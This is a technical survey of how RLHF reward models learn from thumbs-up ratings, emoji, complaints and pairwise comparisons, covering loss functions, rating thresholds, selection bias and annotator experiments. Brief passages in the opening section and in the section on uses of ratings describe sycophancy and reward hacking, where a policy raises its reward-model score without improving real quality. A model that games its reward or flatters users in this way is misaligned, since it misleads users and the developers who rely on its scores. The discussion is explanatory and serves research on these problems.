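# Training reward models on single-message ratings and other dialogue feedback

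## From a thumbs up to a reward: the background

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training chatbots and other AI systems on people's judgements of their output. Developers use these judgements to fit a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. They then train the chatbot, called the policy, to produce responses that score well. Most research uses pairwise comparisons, in which a paid worker reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. People who use chatbots in daily life instead mostly judge one message at a time, with a thumb, an emoji or a complaint. A judgement of one response is called a single-message rating, and it is binary if it can take only two values.

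### What one reply can yield

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether cooked rice keeps in the freezer, and the chatbot replies that it does, for about a month. The user might press a thumbs up or a heart, flag the message and pick "inaccurate" from a list of reasons, or write back that the answer left out how to cool the rice first. If the product showed two answers side by side, they might choose one. They might also rephrase the question or close the window, which people do both when an answer was useless and when it was all they needed.

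*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classifies these signals by six attributes, including how many responses the person judges at once and whether the person means to give feedback. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly distinguishes explicit from implicit feedback, absolute from relative feedback, and feedback on single steps from feedback on whole episodes. Four distinctions matter most for dialogue.

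| Signal | Usual source | Explicit or implicit | Responses judged | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | User, sometimes crowdworker | Explicit | One | Message |
| Heart or other emoji | User | Mostly explicit | One | Message |
| Flag with a reason | User | Explicit | One | Message |
| Written correction or complaint | User or crowdworker | Mostly explicit | One | Message |
| Choice between two answers | Crowdworker, sometimes user | Explicit | Two | Message |
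| Rephrased question | User | Implicit | One | Message |
| Continuing, or silence | User | Implicit | One | Message or conversation |
| Overall score for a chat | Crowdworker | Explicit | All in the chat | Conversation |

The source of a rating matters because crowdworkers and users know different things. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to judge responses to prompts written mostly by customers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on that work, says that a labeller who reads only the prompt may mistake what its writer wanted. Users know what they wanted, but their ratings may encourage sycophancy, meaning responses that please users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists as an open question whether the person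 who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers.

Explicit feedback is something a person does to judge a response. Implicit feedback is behaviour that developers read as a judgement, although the person had some other purpose. According to the 2023 survey, explicit feedback is easier to learn from, but implicit feedback is easier to collect. In chat, the two can be hard to tell apart. A user may send a heart to rate the answer, or simply out of friendliness. A user who types a correction is partly judging the answer and partly trying to get a better one. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) looks for feedback in the user's next message and divides negative feedback into four types: pointing out an error and correcting it, pointing it out without a correction, asking for clarification, and rephrasing. When two types fit, annotators choose the one that comes earlier in this list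 because it carries more information.

Researchers have to define an implicit signal before they can count it. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on the character chatbots that Meta runs on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, treats a user as having continued if the conversation goes on within ten minutes of a response. By that definition, a user who leaves satisfied has stopped, just like one who leaves dissatisfied. Implicit feedback can also come from people comparing responses. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) found that their mouse movements made reward models considerably better at predicting their preferences.

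Rating a whole conversation at once creates a problem that reinforcement learning researchers call credit assignment. If someone gives a twenty-message conversation two stars out of five, a developer still has to work out which messages caused the low rating. A thumbs up or down on a single message avoids most of this difficulty, though people can still be reacting to something that happened three turns earlier.

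### The training pipeline

The starting point is a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. It continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, a model given a question about the capital of France may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to imitate good responses to prompts. The InstructGPT team used about 13,000 prompts at this stage, with responses that labellers had written.

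The next step is to train the reward model. OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. The team took a fine-tuned language model, removed the final layer, which turns its internal state into words, and trained the model to output a single number instead. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, because training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable.

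In the last step, reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. This step used 31,000 further prompts and no new human labels. Each round consists of one prompt and one response. Nie and colleagues also hold the earlier conversation fixed and optimise only the final reply. Because the usual pipeline already works message by message, a reward model trained on thumbs ratings can be used in it without changing the rest, which is harder to do with a score for a whole conversation.

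Left alone, this step would push the policy towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. The standard safeguard is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response, $r$ for the reward model's score, $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, the policy maximises

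$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The expectation is over responses sampled from the policy. If the policy has become 20 times as likely as the reference to give a certain answer, the logarithm is about 3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ that answer needs 0.3 more reward to offset the penalty. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to where it began. The penalty limits only how far the policy moves, so it is the same for a drift towards flattery as for an equally large drift towards accuracy. It can therefore slow the exploitation of a flawed reward model but cannot fix the flaw.

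Developers have since added several methods to this recipe. Lambert, whose book covers practice up to November 2026, describes reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics, and a newer stage called distillation, in which one final model learns from several specialised teacher models. Some methods also train the policy directly on human labels, without a separate reward model. Developers still rely on human judgement mainly where no program can check the answer, as with style and preferences that are hard to put into a rule. Most of what people react to in conversation is of this kind.

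### Two losses

A reward model learns by minimising a loss, a number that is large when the model's scores fit the human labels badly. Comparisons and single-message ratings require different losses.

For comparisons the usual choice rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength $p$ and sets the chance that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ turns this into a function of the difference between two scores:

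$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z}).$$

Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, for each pair of a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

For a rating of one response, the usual loss is binary cross-entropy. Let $s$ be 1 if the response received the rating in question and 0 if not, and let $u(x,y)$ be the model's score, which $\sigma$ converts into a predicted probability:

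$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}} = -\big[s \log \sigma(u(x,y)) + (1-s)\log(1-\sigma(u(x,y)))\big].$$

A reward model trained in this way is a pointwise classifier. (Nie and colleagues use "pointwise" differently, for a model that scores one response at a time but learns from pairs through the Bradley-Terry loss.) What the model learns depends heavily on which messages are labeled 0. One option is to discard unrated messages and contrast thumbs up with thumbs down. For most of the Meta models, $s$ is instead 0 whenever the reaction did not occur, so an ignored message counts the same as a disliked one when training a thumbs-up model.

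In the rice example, suppose a half-trained reward model scores response A, "Yes, for about a month; cool it quickly first", at 1.2 and response B, "Yes, it freezes well", at 0.2. The table gives the loss for three possible labels, first at those scores and then after adding 5 to both.

| Label | Loss at 1.2 and 0.2 | Loss at 6.2 and 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B (Bradley-Terry) | 0.31 | 0.31 |
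| Thumbs up on A (cross-entropy) | 0.26 | 0.002 |
| Thumbs down on B (cross-entropy) | 0.80 | 5.21 |

The Bradley-Terry loss does not change, because the difference between the scores is still 1. The InstructGPT team therefore had to set the zero point by hand, shifting the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0. The cross-entropy loss does change, because a score of 5.2 means that B will almost certainly get a thumbs up, and a thumbs down contradicts that prediction. A comparison also pushes A's score up and B's down by the same amount, while a thumb directly moves only the score of the response it rates, and any effect on other responses comes from how the model generalises.

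### Why research settled on pairs and products on thumbs

Learning from comparisons is older than chatbots. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) studied agents in environments that supply no reward. It had a human overseer choose between two short segments of behaviour, and kept the number of such questions as low as possible. Researchers later applied the approach to text.

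The main reason for collecting comparisons instead of ratings is the belief that people compare more easily and consistently than they grade. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) calls this an assumption, which seems right. The 2023 survey states it as a general finding and offers an explanation. Someone who grades a single response needs a baseline and tends to take it from how the system usually performs, so the same answer can get a high rating from someone used to a weak chatbot and a low one from someone used to a strong chatbot. In a comparison, the baseline is the other response, which the experimenter controls. Comparing is still not easy, and OpenAI's trained labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of InstructGPT comparisons.

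A second argument often made alongside this one is that people are better at choosing between responses than at writing good ones, as Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. This is a reason to prefer comparisons to written demonstrations, but not to thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, which don't require writing either.

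Ranking is also efficient, because a labeller who orders nine responses implicitly makes 36 comparisons after reading the prompt once. But these comparisons overlap heavily. When the InstructGPT team shuffled such pairs into one dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, so the team had to process all pairs from a prompt together.

Comparisons also have drawbacks. Each label records only which response won, not by how much or why, and the 2023 survey warns that reward models trained on comparisons can learn to rely on irrelevant features that happen to correlate with winning. Nor do comparisons require the Bradley-Terry loss. Sun and van der Schaar note that researchers adopted it largely on heuristic grounds, and that a plain classifier that treats chosen responses as positives and rejected ones as negatives often does better when labels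 are noisy. The case for comparisons therefore depends more on how people judge than on the mathematics of the loss.

Comparisons are harder to collect in products. Somebody must pay to generate a second response, and the user has to read both and choose before the conversation can go on. Unlike a crowdworker, a user in the middle of a task isn't paid to do this, and the choice can seem pointless if the two answers are much alike. Lambert reproduces a case in which ChatGPT offered him two nearly identical answers. Arena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of different models, avoids this problem because people go there to compare. Elsewhere, users can simply ignore the thumbs up and thumbs down buttons under each message, and Lambert counts these buttons among the most common ways of collecting feedback from deployed models.

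Data in one format can sometimes be converted to the other. If several responses to one prompt have ratings, a developer can pair the highest-rated response with a lower-rated one and train on the pair. Ordinary chat logs seldom allow this, because each prompt usually has only one response. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* that an edited response forms a natural pair with its original.

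### Four uses of a rating

The most direct way to use ratings is to train a reward model on them, then use reinforcement learning to train a policy to maximize the reward model's score. This use is also the most vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without improving what the score was meant to measure.

Developers can also use ratings to choose training data, most often through rejection sampling. In the version that Nie and colleagues use, developers take a prompt from recent user traffic, generate several responses with a suitable model, score each with a reward model, and keep the best one if its score clears a fixed threshold. They then use the surviving prompts and responses for supervised fine-tuning. Meta judged its predictors of thumbs up and of continued conversation too open to reward hacking for direct reinforcement learning, but used them to help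 rank responses here. The policy still learns from the scores, but only by imitating responses that a model has already produced, so it cannot search step by step for whatever scores highest. A developer can apply the same procedure when the chatbot is in use, generating several answers and showing only the best.

Developers can also use a reward model to check a new model before deploying it. They run the new model and its predecessor on the same prompts and count how often the reward model scores the new response higher. This win rate is unreliable if the same reward model guided the training, since the new model may have learned the reward model's errors. Nie and colleagues therefore also calculate the win rate with a second preference model, which takes both responses as input together and supplies no reward during training.

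Ratings also help developers find failures. For this purpose, a few written complaints can be more useful than many thumbs up or down, because users explain what went wrong, and their complaints are useful even if those users aren't typical. Meta changed the questions it asked its paid annotators in response to feedback from its live product. A skewed sample of ratings can still reveal a bug, but a reward model trained on it will reproduce the skew in its scores, so training requires more representative data.

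## What a rating reveals that a comparison does not, and the reverse

A thumbs up depends on the answer, the person judging it, and the subject of the conversation. Users differ in how good an answer must be before they approve of it, and the same user may be quicker to send a heart during a role-play than while debugging code. Statisticians who study tests and surveys have worked on this problem for about a century, and their models show fairly precisely what a developer can learn from ratings and from comparisons.

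### One model for both labels

Let $q(x,y)$ be the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $\tau_i(x)$ be the threshold of user $i$ for prompts like $x$. The threshold covers both the user's standards and the bother of pressing a button, so it is high in a product where few people rate. The user presses thumbs up when

$$q(x,y) + \varepsilon > \tau_i(x),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise from mood, haste or misreading. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, then

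$$\Pr(\text{thumbs up}) = \sigma\big(q(x,y) - \tau_i(x)\big).$$

The statistician Georg Rasch published this formula in 1960 for school tests, with a pupil's ability in place of quality and a question's difficulty in place of the threshold. Test designers face the same ambiguity, since a pupil can answer correctly because the pupil is able or because the question is easy.

Now suppose the same user reads two responses to one prompt. The user picks the first if $q_1 + \varepsilon_1 > q_2 + \varepsilon_2$. The user's threshold would be subtracted from both sides, so it cancels. A strict user and a lenient one therefore choose alike, and the chance of picking the first response depends only on $q_1 - q_2$. Louis Leon Thurstone proposed a model of this kind in 1927, with normally distributed noise. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) show in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*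 that the Bradley-Terry formula follows if each noise term instead has a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. They interpret the noise as the personal biases of annotators drawn at random.

The Rasch and Bradley-Terry models are closely related. If one user judges two answers to the same prompt separately and approves of only one, the odds that it is the first are

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{up on 1, not on 2})}{\Pr(\text{up on 2, not on 1})} = \frac{e^{q_1-\tau}}{e^{q_2-\tau}} = e^{q_1-q_2},$$

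which is the Bradley-Terry rule, without the threshold. Two ratings by one person can therefore replace a comparison, though ordinary chat logs rarely contain such pairs.

### What each label leaves undetermined

Adding 5 to both scores in the rice example left the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, both prove that the same holds for any constant $c(x)$ added to all scores for a prompt. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives a more general result, that comparisons determine scores up to a common shift, provided that a chain of comparisons links every item to every other. Standard preference data have no such chain between prompts, because annotators compare answers about freezing rice only with other answers about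 freezing rice. Each prompt therefore has its own free constant. A neural network still outputs some level for each prompt, since it uses the same weights for all of them, but the training labels do not determine that level.

Sun and colleagues argue for letting annotators compare responses to different prompts, which would restore the links between prompts. This is mathematically possible, but it is unclear whether people can consistently judge, for example, whether a decent haiku is better than a decent bug fix.

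Comparisons also measure differences in quality relative to annotator noise. The Bradley-Terry derivation assumes that this noise is equally large for every prompt. If annotators disagree more about jokes than about arithmetic, the same gap in quality will produce a smaller gap in scores for jokes. This matters when a developer has to trade quality on one kind of prompt for quality on another. Suppose a new model gives slightly better answers to most questions and much worse answers to a few. A list of winners does not show whether the new model is better overall. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no training algorithm that uses only such ordinal data can always find the model people would most prefer.

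Ratings cannot separate the overall quality of the responses to a prompt from the threshold for that prompt, because raising both by the same amount leaves every rating probability unchanged. If all thresholds were equal, ratings would place every response to every prompt on one scale, which within-prompt comparisons cannot do. When thresholds differ by topic, ratings place $q - \tau$ on that scale, so part of the information they add to comparisons is about users' thresholds.

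### Where the offset cancels and where it does damage

In the table, coding and role-play answers come in the same two qualities, but users have a higher threshold for coding.

| Answer | Quality | Threshold | Difference | Chance of thumbs up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good coding | 2 | 8 | −6 | 0.25% |
| Poor coding | 0 | 8 | −8 | 0.03% |
| Good role-play | 2 | 5 | −3 | 4.7% |
| Poor role-play | 0 | 5 | −5 | 0.67% |

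If a pointwise classifier trained on all these messages together learns its task perfectly, it will predict the values in the last column and so score the poor role-play answer above the good coding answer. More data will not fix this, because the classifier is already predicting thumbs correctly.

Responses within each topic are still ranked correctly, so the offset does no harm when a developer generates several responses to one prompt and keeps the best. In theory, it is also harmless in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and a constant added to all rewards for a prompt cancels when these probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. Both claims hold only if the offset depends on the prompt alone. A classifier may instead learn to associate playful text with thumbs-up ratings,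 and will then favour the playful answer to a coding question too. Meta found topic shortcuts of this sort in its own reward models.

A developer who applies one cut-off across prompts can end up with bad training data. Keeping every answer with a predicted thumbs-up rate above 0.5% would retain both role-play answers, one of which is poor, and discard both coding answers, leaving no code in the data.

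The obvious fix is to subtract each prompt's average score. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this with six existing reward models on HelpSteer, a dataset in which paid annotators rated answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They estimated each prompt's average from twelve separately generated responses, subtracted it, and kept the top 30% of answers. With the original scores, the selected answers had a mean rating of 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for a random selection. After the subtraction, the mean fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six models, although the ranking within each prompt had not changed. Some prompts had better answers than others, and the subtraction removed that information. Surprisingly, the largest drop occurred in a model trained on pairwise comparisons. Its loss function does not constrain a prompt's average score, but the averages it learned still helped identify better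 answers.

They also trained small reward models on HelpSteer ratings with three versions of the loss. One matched each prompt's average score to its average rating, another used averages shuffled between prompts, and the third did not use averages. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained with correct averages selected answers rated 0.12 points higher than those selected by the model trained without averages. The model trained without averages was slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt (76.1% against 75.3% of pairs), so benchmarks that test only this kind of ranking would favour it even though it selected worse answers.

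This result supports absolute ratings, but it does not apply directly to thumbs ratings. HelpSteer's annotators were paid to rate every answer on a common scale, so their averages should mostly reflect quality. A prompt's average thumbs-up rate also reflects the threshold, so subtracting that average removes both the threshold and the average quality of the answers. In a preliminary test, the model fine-tuned on the better selection also showed no benefit. Cut-offs transfer poorly between datasets. For five of the six models, a score that kept 30% of answers in one half of HelpSteer kept 46% to 60% in HelpSteer2, a later dataset.

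### When comparing beats scoring

Comparisons remove the threshold but give less detail. In principle, a score from 0 to 100 contains more information than a choice between two items, and anyone with two scores can tell which is higher. Turning scores into a comparison this way can lose information but never add it, by a theorem in information theory called the data processing inequality, so scores should always be at least as good as comparisons.

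Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, showed that this argument fails for people. They gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, with 100 workers per task. Each worker either gave numbers or chose the larger of two items, at random. The researchers then converted the numbers into choices and counted the mistakes. For two tasks without a correct answer they counted disagreements instead. These are the figures from the 2015 paper:

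| Task | Error when workers compared | Error when workers scored |
|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% |
| Age from a photograph | 13% | 17% |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% |
| Quality of an advertising tagline | 44% | 42% |
| Relevance of a search result | 31% | 35% |

Comparing gave fewer errors in six tasks and took less time in all seven. People do not compare two things by first scoring each one, so the data processing inequality does not apply. The advantage in accuracy was large for circles but absent for taglines, which are probably the closest of the seven tasks to judging a chatbot's prose. The 2014 version reported a much larger gap for distances, with 46% errors among scorers instead of 20%.

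Comparisons have less noise per answer than scores, but each one also gives less detail. Shah and colleagues therefore worked out the smallest error that any estimation method can guarantee with each type of judgement. With $n$ measurements spread evenly over $d$ items, the squared error per item is $d\,v/n$ for scores with noise variance $v$. For comparisons under Thurstone's model, the error is also proportional to $d$ times the noise variance and shrinks with $n$, but the constant is different. The better choice therefore depends on the noise and the spread of the items' qualities, not on the number of items or measurements. They advise collecting a few judgements of each type on items with known answers and measuring the noise before choosing.

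The theorem is less decisive than it looks, because even if every quality is within one noise standard deviation of the mean quality, its lower and upper limits on the constant for comparisons differ by a factor of more than 500 million. Still, the advice fit the paper's data. With five workers' answers pooled, comparisons had about half the squared error of scores for distances (0.168 against 0.330), while scores had slightly less error for spelling, where the two kinds of answer had been about equally noisy.

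Unlike these scores, a thumb has only two values, so it gives no more detail than a comparison, and pressing it takes far less effort than estimating an area. The theorem also assumes that every rater uses the same scale and adds only random noise, which averages out as more ratings are collected. But the threshold for a thumbs-up can differ by topic, and collecting more ratings does not remove that difference.

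### What a rare reaction is worth

Rarity limits ratings too, and its cost is easy to calculate. A pointwise classifier's score is an estimate of the log-odds of the reaction, $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability. For a label $s$ of 1 or 0, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to $z$ is $s - p$. The variance of that slope, known as the Fisher information, measures how much one label reveals about $z$:

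$$I = p(1-p).$$

An even comparison, which either response is equally likely to win, has $p = 0.5$ and $I = 0.25$. A reaction that occurs on 0.1% of messages has $I \approx 0.001$, so each message provides about 1/250 as much information. Estimating the log-odds with a standard error of 0.1 takes 100 units of information, or about 400 even comparisons or 100,000 messages.

For a large product, 100,000 messages may be easier to get than 400 paid comparisons. Nearly all the information comes from the messages that get a reaction, and the total over $N$ messages is about $Np$, the number of reactions received. A thousand thumbs therefore carry about as much information as 4,000 even comparisons. But this is information about the log-odds of a thumb, $q - \tau$, which may or may not track quality. Comparisons also carry less information when the winner is obvious, falling to 0.05 each at $p =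 0.95$.

Developers often deal with rare labels by upsampling, which means repeating the positive examples or dropping most of the negative ones. This makes training easier but adds no information, and it distorts the predicted probabilities. Raising the share of positives from 0.1% to 10% multiplies the odds by

$$\frac{0.1/0.9}{0.001/0.999} = 111,$$

and so adds $\log 111 \approx 4.7$ to the log-odds. To undo the distortion, the developer subtracts 4.7 from the classifier's output before applying $\sigma$. A message that seems to have a 20% chance of a thumbs up has odds of 0.25. Dividing by 111 gives 0.00225, or a chance of about 0.2%.

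Applying the same correction of 4.7 to every message doesn't change the ranking. The correction matters when the developer uses the output as a probability, for example to set a cut-off or to combine it with predictions of other reactions. It also matters when the developer balances each topic separately, because its size then differs by topic. Raising coding from 0.1% to 10% adds 4.7, while raising role-play from 1% to 10% adds 2.4. Balancing by topic therefore removes the difference in base rates between topics, including any part that reflects quality, much as subtracting the average did in the HelpSteer experiment.

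### Who presses the button

Users do their own upsampling when they decide whether to rate. Imagine 1,000 good answers, of which users rate 1%, and 100 bad answers, of which they rate 10%. If every thumb is accurate, there will be 10 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down. The positivity rate is 50%, although 91% of the answers are good. In general,

$$\text{observed odds of thumbs up} = \text{true odds of a good answer} \times \frac{r_+}{r_-},$$

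where $r_+$ and $r_-$ are the chances that a user rates a good and a bad answer. Here the true odds are 10 to 1 and the ratio is 1 to 10. The algebra is the same as for upsampling, except that developers know how they resampled their own data and usually do not know $r_+$ and $r_-$.

When dissatisfied users rate more often than satisfied ones, the harm to a reward model trained to distinguish thumbs up from thumbs down depends on whether that gap varies by topic or by response. If dissatisfied users are ten times as likely to rate in every topic, all log-odds of a thumbs up drop by 2.3 and the ranking stays the same. If they are ten times as likely for coding but only twice as likely for role-play, coding scores drop further than role-play scores, which adds another topic offset. The harm is worst when the gap depends on the response itself. If users mark down long wrong answers but ignore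 short wrong ones, the model will misrank answers to the same prompt, and comparing answers within the prompt will not cancel the error.

Silence is no substitute for the missing thumbs down. In the example, 1,080 answers received no rating, and 990 of them were good. A thumbs down requires a user to fall below a second, lower threshold, and silence covers everything between the two thresholds as well as all the users who never look at the buttons. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write a positive reaction such as a like or a copied answer as a product:

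$$\text{reaction} = \text{preference} \times \text{action}.$$

A reaction appears only if the user likes the response and also chooses to react. A classifier that counts silence as 0 learns the probability that both happen. This is a sound way to predict reactions, and it ranks responses correctly by satisfaction if satisfied users are equally likely to react to every response. But a reaction rate of 0.2% could mean that 90% of users were satisfied and few of them reacted, or that 10% were satisfied and a larger share of them reacted.

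The standard correction for unequal rating is inverse-propensity weighting, which divides each rating by the chance that the user would give it (the propensity). In the example, each thumbs up counts 1/0.01 = 100 times and each thumbs down 1/0.1 = 10 times. The weighted totals are 1,000 and 100, which give the correct 91%. But the developer needs separate propensities for satisfied and dissatisfied users. If the developer knows only that users rated 20 of 1,100 answers, every rating gets the same weight of 55 and the estimate stays at 50%. Weighting also cannot correct for users who never rate, and at a propensity of 0.1% a single mistaken click counts a thousand times.

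Wang and colleagues tested several corrections by hiding labels in three public datasets. On HelpSteer, a model that treated silence as negative explained 12% of the variance in the true labels, and inverse-propensity weighting explained 6%. Positive-unlabelled learning, a family of methods that treats silent cases as a mixture of good and bad, explained up to 28%. Their own method, which estimates satisfaction and the tendency to act together, explained 31%. They prove that it is unbiased if its estimated probabilities for the hidden groups are correct, but those probabilities are hard to estimate. The feedback was simulated, and even in their sparsest test one in ten satisfied users reacted.

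### A Bayesian correction for sparse thumbs

A developer may only want to know what share of answers is good. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, try to estimate it from thumbs alone. If $g$ is the share of good answers in a topic, the counts give two equations:

$$\frac{\text{thumbs up}}{\text{messages}} = g\,r_+, \qquad \frac{\text{thumbs down}}{\text{messages}} = (1-g)\,r_-.$$

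The numbers of thumbs up and thumbs down depend on three unknowns: the share of good answers, how often satisfied users rate, and how often dissatisfied users rate. The 10 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down on 1,100 messages could come from a product with 91% good answers if dissatisfied users rate ten times as often as satisfied ones, or from one with 9% good answers if satisfied users rate ten times as often. Collecting more ratings of this kind can't show which is true.

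One solution is to add assumptions about how people rate. The model sorts messages into topics and estimates all topics together, so ratings from other topics help estimate those with few ratings. It initially assumes that about 7% of satisfied users rate and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to do so, with wide margins around both numbers. It assumes little about quality itself.

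One experiment used 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four responses per prompt and quality scores from GPT-4. A score of 7 or more out of 10 counted as good, which made the true share of good answers 62.5%. In each topic, simulated satisfied users rated between 2% and 12% of answers, and dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to rate.

| Method | Estimated share of good answers | Error in points |
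|---|---|---|
| Plain average of thumbs | 26.2% | 36.3 |
| Inverse-propensity weighting by topic | 37.9% | 24.6 |
| Bayesian model, equal rating by satisfied and dissatisfied users | 36.4% | 26.1 |
| Bayesian model, separate rates with weak assumptions | 30.0% | 32.5 |
| Bayesian model with assumptions about rating behaviour | 54.8% | 7.7 |

Weighting by topic failed because it assumed that satisfied and dissatisfied users in the same topic were equally likely to rate. In all 50 repeated simulations, the last model's 95% interval contained the true value, but it was typically 40 points wide. When dissatisfied users were no more likely to rate than satisfied ones, the correction increased the error to 12.5 points, from 2.5 for the plain average.

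The simulation's setup also favored the method. The assumed rate of 7% is exactly the average of the range from which the simulator drew its rates. Simulated users rated 16.7% of messages, compared with the 0.5% to 5% that Morandi and Viswanathan cite for real products. Their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings always matched message quality. The clustering step also discarded about half the responses because their prompts fitted no topic.

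A real developer would have to choose the assumptions, and the paper suggests deriving them from the product's dashboard by supposing that half the answers are good. That sets $r_+$ to twice the thumbs-up rate, so the first equation gives $g = 50\%$ whatever the real quality. The wide margins let the estimate move, but the overall counts give no reason to raise or lower it. Since the paper recommends setting the assumptions once and not changing them, the method seems better suited to tracking changes in quality than to measuring its level.

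Paying for a few labels would help more. If reliable annotators judged 400 random messages, a developer could estimate a true share of 62.5% with a 95% interval less than 10 points wide. Knowing $g$, the developer could also solve the two equations for $r_+$ and $r_-$, the propensities needed to weight the thumbs users have already given.

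## Experiments in which the same responses are rated and compared

Comparisons are often said to be more reliable than ratings. That could mean that different people agree more often when they compare, that one person is more likely to give the same verdict twice, or that the labels train better reward models. A format can do better on one of these measures and worse on another. Several teams have tested these claims by keeping the responses fixed and changing only how people judge them. The experiments with human judges date from 2018 to 2024 and used much weaker systems than today's, so their absolute figures are out of date. The differences they found between the formats are probably less dated, though close calls must be more common now that fewer responses are plainly bad.

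### How often ratings and choices conflict

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, took 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. Thirteen workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk scored the 1,000 responses one at a time from 1 to 7. Thirteen others read the responses in pairs and either chose the better one or called them equal. Four workers judged each item. The researchers pooled the judgements of three of them, turned the scores into choices (a 5 beats a 4), and cross-tabulated the results:

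| | Choosers: equal | Choosers: first better | Choosers: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First scored higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second scored higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats agreed on 40.6% of pairs, and the paper's headline result is the disagreement on the other 60% or so. Most of that disagreement involved ties. In 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, while the two produced opposite winners in only 14.2%. The average gap between the two scores was smaller when the winners were opposite (1.28 points) than when they matched (1.58), so opposite winners were more common among pairs with close scores.

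The headline figure of 60% also lacks a baseline. Different workers did the rating and the choosing, so the figure mixes the effect of the format with ordinary disagreement between people. The paper reports a score of 62.7% for how well a fourth worker's choices matched the majority of the other three, with half a point whenever only one side called a tie. Scoring the table above in the same way gives 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1%, so ratings matched choices about as well as one worker's choices matched other workers' choices. Both scores are low, since random verdicts with the table's totals would score 56%. The table pools three workers on both sides, which should remove some noise. A format effect could explain why the match was still no better, but the 60% does not measure that effect.

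The workers' written explanations show that the feedback format can matter in particular cases. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question that followed a long list of rules, and both responses broke the rules. Two of the three workers who compared the responses preferred the second, one of them because it turned the task into a riddle while the first was boring. Raters who saw the second response alone checked it against the rules and gave it a 2, while the first response got a 4. When comparing two failed responses, workers seem to have stopped considering whether either one did what the prompt asked.

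Bansal and colleagues also tried a format halfway between the two, in which annotators saw both responses together but still scored each from 1 to 7. On 500 pairs, the winners implied by these joint scores conflicted with those implied by the separate scores 58% of the time, almost as often as direct choices did. This suggests that seeing the other response changes the judgement, whether annotators score or choose. The evidence is thin, however, because the paper does not state whether people or a model gave the joint scores, or how often a second round of separate scores would have conflicted with the first.

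Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had the same people rate and compare responses in one sitting and found far less conflict between the two. For each prompt, annotators scored two responses on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities, then stated which response was better and by how much. The correlation between the stated preference and the difference in helpfulness scores was 0.90. This is unsurprising, because annotators had just scored both responses and would have had to contradict themselves to prefer the one they had rated less helpful.

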